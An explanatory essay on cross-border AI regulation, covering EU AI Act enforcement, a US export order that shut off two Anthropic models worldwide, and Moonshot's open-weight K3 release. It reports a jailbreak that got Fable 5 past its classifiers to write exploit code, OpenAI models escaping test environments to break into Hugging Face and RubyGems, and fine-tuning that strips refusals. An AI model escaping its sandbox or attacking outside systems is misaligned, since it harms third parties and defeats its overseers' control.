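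Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody found out whether companies would have left. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco. That is only weak evidence of how they would have responded to SB 1047, since SB 53 required less of them.

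In 2025, OpenAI responded to a British consultation on copyright, in which the government preferred to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. OpenAI rejected the opt-out and asked for a broad exception to copyright, relying less on threats than on the argument that the exception would bring investment. Parliament passed a data law that June without any such exception, and OpenAI continued to offer ChatGPT in Britain.

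A threat to withdraw is fairly credible when the market is small or the rule would be very expensive to follow. It becomes less credible as the market grows, because leaving would give competitors more customers. A threat to invest elsewhere is easier to carry out and harder to check, since a company can always say it would have built more under different rules. The warnings may still have had an effect, because governments may yield to threats that companies would never have carried out.

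### Manus leaves China

Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, did move. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports for its users. The company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company that summer and laid off staff in China. Meta bought Manus that December.

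China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus in January 2026. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, prohibited the acquisition in a single sentence and told the parties to withdraw from it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) links the decision to Beijing's apparent concern about the transfer of advanced technology.

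The Commission blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus through a foreign investment security review, rather than export controls or competition law. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* describes the review as an obscure procedure that China had never publicly used before, under rules that took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, says the order is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under those rules.

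The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to a particular company. The law firm O'Melveny takes this as a sign that officials were looking past the Singapore business to the Chinese one behind it. It warns that moving abroad does not free a company from Chinese scrutiny if its founders, core technology or research facilities came from mainland China or still have connections there.

Meta complied. It had barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems since the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus told some users it would delete data they had created since 29 December, when Meta took over. The founders were back in control by September, as China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports,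 but the company's future ownership was still unsettled. One option under discussion was for the Chinese company Tencent to become the largest shareholder.

China therefore reversed the sale but not Manus's move to Singapore, where the company continued to operate. The Chinese government probably had influence over the founders through their ties to China, and over Meta because Chinese companies buy a lot of advertising from it. A developer without such ties would have been harder to influence.

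Manus is an imperfect test of whether frontier developers can leave. It built its agent on other companies' models, so it had no large training clusters to move and far less to lose than a company like OpenAI. It probably moved to be closer to foreign customers and investors, not to avoid Chinese safety rules. Even so, the Chinese government did not publicly stop this fairly mobile company from leaving, but decided ten months later that an American company could not own it.

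Most other governments have less power over a departing developer than the United States or China do. A company that left Britain or Canada could keep its American chips, banks and investors, so it would avoid most of the losses that Redwood describes. Britain or Canada could still regulate the company's sales within its borders, but could not easily stop the company from training models elsewhere.

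### Training abroad without leaving

A British developer may not need to leave Britain to avoid a British rule. Stability AI is an English company known for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the company in January 2023 for training the model on millions of Getty's pictures without permission.

Stability told the court that training involved downloading each picture from the internet, storing it on an Amazon computing cluster, and making temporary copies in the chips' memory. It accepted that at least some of the pictures came from Getty's websites. But the cluster was outside the United Kingdom, and Getty's claim about training depended on acts inside the country.

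Getty dropped its training claim against Stability AI shortly before closing arguments in summer 2025. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the judge noted that Getty had acknowledged there was no evidence of training in the UK. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) considers that the claim could not succeed because the computing took place abroad, outside the reach of UK copyright law, even though Stability was a British company with developers in the country.

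The court never decided whether the training would have been lawful in Britain. The judge made no finding about where it took place, because Getty no longer contested the point. In a later High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she dismissed the abandoned claims but asked for the order to explain how they had ended, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them.

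Getty's other argument could have made the location of training much less important. British law forbids people to import or distribute an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An article made abroad can count as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were such an article.

The High Court rejected Getty's claim in November 2025 because the model did not store copies of the pictures, as Getty accepted. *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* (Gringras and Righini, 2025) concluded that unless an appeal changed the law, companies that train outside the UK "face little legal threat inside it".

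The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, which no court had considered before. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing at the Court of Appeal in 2026. If Getty wins, British copyright law could apply to a model trained abroad once somebody brings its weights into the country. It would probably still not apply to a model that British customers use on foreign servers, because the High Court did not regard remote use as importing the model. A developer could then train and host a model abroad and still sell access to people in Britain.

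Stability may not have chosen the location for legal reasons. It said it was using the cluster to offer computing power to academic and other non-profit researchers. Other developers now have a reason to train where copyright law is more favourable. Getty is still suing in the United States, where it recently moved its case from Delaware to California, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. It alleges that the training took place in the United States, so an American court may decide whether a British company was allowed to train on Getty's photographs.

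## Do a large market's strict rules reach developers abroad?

Stability AI did its training outside the reach of British copyright law, but a developer that trains abroad still needs customers. If a strict market has enough of them, developers may find it easiest to follow its rules everywhere, including in countries with no rules of their own. The strictest large market would then set the standard for the world, and the most permissive country would have little influence.

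### The California effect and the Brussels effect

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how a large market's strict rules can spread. California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers did not want to give up its millions of drivers. Once they were building cleaner cars for California, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and in 1990 Congress brought the national standards up to California's. German carmakers that exported to the United States also supported stricter standards in Europe.

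Vogel's "California effect" requires a large, rich market with strict rules and outside producers that depend on selling there. It also requires other governments to raise their own standards, often because those producers want their competitors at home to face the same costs. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites later evidence that countries with more multinational companies and more imports tend to have stricter car emission standards.

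Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued that the European Union's rules can often spread without other governments acting, because companies may apply them worldwide when one version of a product is cheaper than two. She named this the Brussels effect in 2012 and gave it five conditions. The market must be large, its officials must be able to write and enforce detailed rules, and they must choose strict ones. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as the EU's 450 million consumers, rather than something like a ship, whose owner can change its flag to avoid a rule. Finally, making a separate version for other markets must be difficult or expensive.

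That last condition is often decisive. Suppose a developer makes €2 billion a year in profit in the EU and €8 billion elsewhere, and a new EU rule would cut its profit by 5% wherever it followed the rule. Leaving the EU would cost it €2 billion a year, and following the rule everywhere would cost €0.5 billion. Following it only in the EU would cost €0.1 billion plus the expense of keeping two versions. The developer will therefore follow the rule worldwide only if keeping a second version costs more than €0.4 billion a year.

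If the EU instead bans the model outright, the developer loses the €2 billion whatever it does elsewhere, so it has no reason to give up the other €8 billion. A ban could still stop a model that the developer cannot afford to build without European revenue. In general, though, market pressure spreads conditions of sale much more effectively than prohibitions.

### Which European rules were likely to spread

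Siegmann and Anderljung analysed the first, 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. They distinguished a *de facto* Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules abroad voluntarily, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the rules. They thought both were likely for parts of the Act.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was most likely for some of the systems the draft called "high-risk", such as AI in medical devices and software for managing workers. Duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity can affect a product's basic design, so a company that also wanted a non-compliant version might have to develop two products almost from the start. The European Commission, the EU's executive, estimated that the high-risk rules would add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing such a system. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the draft's prohibitions to have little effect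 abroad. They also expected only a weak effect from the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, because a company can easily leave the notice out elsewhere.

The draft had no special rules for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it might still have a de facto effect on them if developers had to change the models fundamentally to comply. For a frontier model, this depends on the type of rule. A rule about training data affects the model itself, and few companies would pay hundreds of millions of dollars to train a second model without the restriction. A company can much more cheaply limit a rule about the finished model's output to one region, as xAI did with Grok's sexualised images.

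Nobody can yet test the prediction about high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed the rules for them. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028. But the final Act also contains rules for general-purpose models, which are already in force.

### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

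*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) explains that the rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The developer doesn't need an office or data centre in Europe. In the terms used for Heron, the EU is regulating as a receiving country.

Each developer must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, with some exemptions for open-weight models. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also assess and reduce dangers such as loss of control, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 35 times as many, so the presumption covers any frontier model on the European market.

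The copyright duty is the Act's most direct attempt to regulate training in other countries. Under an explanatory passage, developers should meet it wherever they did the copying for training, so that nobody gains an advantage in Europe by training under laxer copyright rules. Such passages guide courts but do not bind them, so it is uncertain whether the duty covers training outside the EU. Even if it does, it only requires developers to have a copyright policy. The Commission could fine a developer for an inadequate policy, but a photographer might still be unable to sue in Europe over copying that happened on an American computer.

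These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn.

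The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company with worldwide sales of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of €1.5 billion even if it earned very little in Europe. Stan adds that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI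 agents had hacked outside organisations.

Staffing may limit the EU's ability to enforce its rules. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the EU AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

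The Act gives the EU power over American developers, but using that power could also provoke retaliation from the United States. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

### What developers did

The EU offers developers a voluntary Code of Practice that details how to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, which reduces paperwork and gives it more legal certainty. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, three weeks after the Commission published the code.

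The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the EU's AI Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not listed either. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

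Several companies have delayed products in Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023, but not to EU users until July, while it dealt with an Irish regulator's questions about privacy. OpenAI's video generator Sora arrived in the EU in February 2025, more than two months after its American launch. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its new AI features in the EU because of the bloc's competition rules for digital platforms, then brought them to European iPhones the following spring. All three companies eventually released their products in Europe, as one would expect in a market too valuable to abandon.

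Meta went further and withheld some of its open-weight models from the EU. In July 2024 it announced that its coming models that could process images as well as text would not be available there, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main complaint was about privacy law and the use of Europeans' data for training. The licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, still did not allow people living in the EU or companies based there to use the models directly, although Europeans could use other companies' products that contained them. Meta still published the weights for the rest of the world.

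It is hard to find a clear case of a frontier developer changing its practice worldwide because of EU law. One possible case predates the AI Act. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and a few weeks later OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of its training data. But Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the setting was not a response to the ban.

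The leading companies' safety practices are a more important candidate for a Brussels effect. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals, including the safety chapter of the EU's code and laws in California, New York and Illinois. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. Several American states appear to be adopting what the EU requires.

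The order of events makes it doubtful that the EU's rules led developers abroad to adopt these practices. Leading AI companies accepted similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the AI Act entered into force and more than a year before the Commission published its code. CSIS describes a "complex coevolution between governments and companies", in which the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did. Illinois also requires independent evaluations, which the text of the AI Act does not. The EU's main contribution was probably to attach a large fine to practices that the companies had already promised to follow.

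Some EU duties automatically have effects outside Europe. Once a developer publishes a summary of its training data for the EU, people everywhere can read it. European officials can also learn about events on American computers from incident reports. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026).

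### What market rules leave out

Herbosch also warns that the Act may not require a report the next time. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation" because it relies on concepts such as "placing on the market". Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security.

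The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the safety duties last from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. Both views can be right about a model that eventually goes on sale in Europe, because its developer must be able to show that it managed the risks from the beginning. They conflict over a model that has not been on sale and may never be. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers are already disputing the Act's reach in the OpenAI and Anthropic investigations.

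In May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. OpenAI did not formally report the incident to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company must report it.

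Withdrawing models from the European market would also do little about those still in testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model and is using another. He suggested regulators could require preventive measures, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs and mainly lacks resources and political backing. The Commission has some practical influence over companies testing new models, because they usually have older ones on sale in Europe and want to stay on good terms with the regulator.

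That influence does not let the EU decide whether a model is trained. A company can train a frontier model in the United States or China and use it internally for months, perhaps to write software or develop the next model, without offering it to anyone in Europe. Several of the worst risks could arise in that time. A foreign government or a criminal group could steal the weights. The developer could lose control of the model, as OpenAI briefly did in July, but with a more capable model and worse consequences. The company's managers or its government could secretly use the model for cyberattacks or to seize power.

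Selling the model creates another gap, because a developer can offer a restricted version in Europe and a looser one elsewhere. Product rules work well when the danger is to the buyer. If a company sells safe medical devices in the EU and worse ones abroad, European patients are still safe. But somebody abroad could use the looser version of a model to design a pathogen or attack Europe's power grids, much as the criminal in Belmora used Heron. The European safeguards would help only if the developer also included them in the version the attacker uses.

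A developer can also give up the European market and publish the weights. Meta could use its licence to forbid Europeans from using Llama 4, but they could still get the weights. The threat of a fine is weakest against a developer with no European sales, staff or assets, because the EU would have to ask another government to help collect the money.

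## When can one government switch off a model for the whole world?

The EU can block a hosted model in its own market, but people elsewhere can still use it. In June 2026, however, the US government used a single letter to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models for everyone in the world, including Americans. One country's restriction therefore applied even in countries with more permissive rules.

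### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The public version, Fable 5, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use such models to find and fix flaws in their software.

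Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Trump administration about the finding.

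On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

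The worldwide shutdown was partly an accident. The order targeted foreigners, so a developer that had verified every customer's nationality could have kept serving Americans. People in other countries would have lost access either way.

The United States did not exempt its allies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, lobbied the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026). Officials indicated that any easing would more likely apply globally, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic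 ban*. At the G7 summit of rich democracies in mid-June, several members suggested giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes the talks as exploratory, with no agreement at the end.

The Commerce Department relented in two steps. On 26 June it allowed a list of trusted partners, all of them American, to use Mythos 5. The partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own could use it too. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. Under the department's conditions, quoted by the technology site 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on procedures for future releases, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier,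 which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI started with about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and released the model more widely in July. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to expect that the government would respond to a refusal with an order.

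### Was the danger real?

A government with a worldwide veto can stop a useful service by overestimating its danger. Anthropic says this happened. It tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit.

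The administration gives a very different account. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, cites David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had destroyed trust.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak. But after eighteen days the government settled for a new classifier and some promises, which suggests the danger was more likely modest than grave. Rozenshtein also writes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk, so it is hard to tell how much the decision was motivated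 by safety.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border, such as machines, software and technical documents. When someone in London uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and only the answers reach London. It is therefore disputed whether Anthropic exported anything by letting foreigners use Fable 5.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. The letter to Anthropic was one of these. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second allows BIS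 to require a licence when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second ground is a strange basis for a rule against all foreigners.

The department's best argument starts from the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department could argue that using a model amounts to a release because of distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way.

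Rozenshtein suggests another argument, based on the models' answers. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. A detailed enough answer about an attack could meet this definition, and Anthropic does send its answers abroad. But Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the two models and did not specify any outputs. The argument also covers only dangerous answers, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers.

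BIS's own past positions count against the department. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it issued opinions that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three are still on BIS's website. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal how the technology works. The rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that distillation is a similarly laborious way to extract a technology, so the mere possibility of distillation should not make access a release either.

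Congress has also acted as if the power did not exist. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. When two senators introduced their version in December 2025, Senator Dave McCormick's office (2025) said that existing law "does not explicitly address remote access to controlled technology". This suggests that the power is missing but does not prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that officials already claim.

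The case against treating ordinary use as an export looks stronger. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights best, but customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would affect only the foreign employees who work with them.

No court has settled whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order had not needed review by other agencies, S&P Global (2026) reports. The government could therefore issue a similar order again. A doubtful legal basis is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because Anthropic disagreed with the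 order but obeyed it within hours. Even a developer that expects to win in court may have to keep its model offline until the court rules.

In November, BIS restricted remote access to chips by regulating the export of the chips themselves, so it didn't have to argue that remote use was an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is about 760 H100s, far less than a frontier training run requires. The rule also gives the United States more say over training and hosting in other countries, because it applies to a Chinese company that rents a data centre in, say, Malaysia.

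### Who can stop a hosted model?

A hosted model is available in a given country only if three governments allow it: those of the developer's home country, the host country where the data centre stands, and the receiving country where the users are. If the receiving government refuses, the developer loses one market. If the home or host government refuses, the model is unavailable worldwide.

In the invented case of Heron, Arden, the home country, could end the service for everyone if its ban also applied to what its companies do abroad. Belmora, which hosts the data centre, could do the same by closing it. Castria could only block the service for Castrians.

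The United States was both home and host country to Anthropic's models in June, so we can't tell from the episode which role gave it more power. The home country's veto is probably harder to escape. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a developer that loses its data centre in one country may be able to copy the weights to another. The host's veto then lasts only until the move is complete, unless the home country forbids it. An order from the home country applies to the company wherever its servers are, and a leading American developer would find it very hard to leave the United States.

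A country that is neither home to the developer nor host to the model's weights cannot make the model available just by permitting it. In June, the British government wanted people in Britain to have Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it did not have the weights and could not override Washington's orders to Anthropic.

The unilateralist's curse therefore works in reverse for a single hosted model. If the home and host countries are different and decide independently, they are like the two reviewers who must both approve a project. With the same 16% error rate, they let a harmful service run only 3% of the time but block a beneficial one 29% of the time. If one country has both roles, as the United States often does, each kind of error occurs 16% of the time.

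A veto over one model is no longer enough if a permissive country has a comparable model of its own, because a user who wants a certain capability needs only one model that provides it. If five countries each host a comparable model from a domestic developer, the chance that at least one wrongly permits a harmful service is 0.58, the same as in the original calculation.

The American order involved both situations. If Anthropic's tests were right, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could already do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so the shutdown could not remove that ability from the world. But Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nobody elsewhere could offer an equal substitute, so the American veto worked while it was in force.

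Even then, the order worked only against customers. Anthropic kept the weights, its American staff could lawfully keep using them, and the company could still train its next model. Chatham House likewise argues that restrictions just before release do not slow frontier development. It also cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against foreign adversaries. Other countries cannot count on a home country's veto to protect them, because it can withhold a model from foreigners and still use it against them.

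### Did the shutdown push other countries to build their own models?

The American veto is powerful only while other countries lack comparable models, and each use gives them a reason to get some. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that governments now have a strong incentive to develop their own frontier models or find less restrictive partners. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, warns that if such blocks become frequent, British companies that build on American models will lag behind their American rivals.

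The evidence that governments have acted on this incentive is weak. They first asked for the American models back, Britain directly and several G7 members through the proposed partners' scheme. Chatham House writes that many countries want more control over the technology they depend on, but neither it nor *Fable's Return and Fallout* names a government that funded a new model because of the shutdown. National programmes had also begun before the shutdown. The EU announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025, and South Korea chose five teams that August to build national models. Some of the money governments have spent since June 2026 would therefore have been spent anyway.

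The outage may also have been too short to change many plans. It lasted less than three weeks, Anthropic's older models kept working, and access came back for all countries. If Washington agreed to a partners' scheme, the allies it covered would have less reason to pay for an inferior model of their own. But the administration changed its policy several times within a month, and a government that depends on American models has to plan for more changes.

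Customers have a similar motive to switch to open-weight models, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines cannot lose it through a letter to the developer. Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer China's open-source models to American technology, but gives no figures for customers who switched after June.

If national programmes follow, the need for American-designed chips will probably keep most of them behind the frontier, though some could match today's best models a few years late. If countries err independently, the chance that at least one wrongly permits a harmful activity would rise from 0.29 with two capable countries to 0.58 with five. The United States may therefore have gained eighteen days of control over one model but made the later risk somewhat higher. The size of that increase depends partly on whether the new developers publish their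 models' weights. If they only host the models, each new home country also gets a veto that it can use when something goes wrong, but it loses that veto once a developer publishes the weights.

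## Why does publishing a model's weights turn one country's permission into everyone's?

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and offered it for eleven days as a hosted service, which the Chinese government could have ordered it to close. On 27 July, Moonshot published the model's weights. People in any country could then run K3 on their own machines, and neither Moonshot nor any government, including China's, could take it away from them. Publishing weights therefore fits the four premises much better than training or hosting a model does.

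### From one upload to every country

Few countries have developers that can build a model as good as K3, but only one of those countries has to permit a release, and uploading the weights costs almost nothing. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights to Hugging Face, an American platform. The United States could have ordered Hugging Face to remove them, but other sites, including Chinese ones, can offer the same files.

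K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). If each parameter takes up one byte, the files total 2.8 terabytes and take a little over six hours to download at one gigabit per second. A data centre with a connection ten times as fast can download them in less than forty minutes. Anyone who has the files can pass them on, so within a day or so nobody could delete all the copies from one place.

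Running the model takes much less equipment than training it. The chips have to hold all the weights in memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so K3 needs at least 35 H100s, plus some extra memory for the computation. That is far more than a home computer has, but far fewer than the 100,000 chips in the earlier example of a frontier training run. Companies, universities, governments and rich criminal groups can buy or rent that many almost anywhere. The effects can then reach people who never downloaded the model, such as the patients of a Castrian hospital.

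Users can also change what they download. The developer of a hosted model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and run separate classifiers on its servers to check what goes in and out. A person who runs the model at home can leave out the classifiers. The refusals are part of the weights, but users can weaken them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own examples. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, lists this among the risks that current rules are not equipped to address, and Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* describes the effort as minimal. Anthropic could respond to the jailbreak of Fable 5 by adding a new classifier for every user, but Moonshot cannot do that for K3.

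The fourth premise is that other countries cannot undo or offset the effects. They can't undo the release. At a discussion convened by China's Supreme People's Court, the scholar Gu Lingyun worried that neither developers nor regulators can follow the files once people have modified them and passed them along. Other countries may still be able to offset the effects, for instance by fixing software that people could use a model to attack, though how hard that is depends on what the model can do.

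### What K3 could do

Four days before K3's weights came out, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, K3 had to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had been the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June.

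But K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

In the other test, K3 had to take over a simulated company network of about twenty machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody tells it to and gives it a way in. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and K3 wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so it would probably do worse against a company with a competent security team.

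K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so an attacker would have little need to fine-tune it. The American models also attacked without restraint, but only because the testers had switched off safeguards that apply to ordinary customers.

Judging by these results, K3 wasn't the catastrophic release the argument is mainly about, but the tests covered little besides hacking, and UK AISI and CAISI call them preliminary. On 23 July the British and American governments knew roughly what K3 could do and that its safeguards were weak, but neither could order Moonshot to wait. They couldn't have done so even if K3 had matched the best American models.

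### The law in the United States, Europe and China

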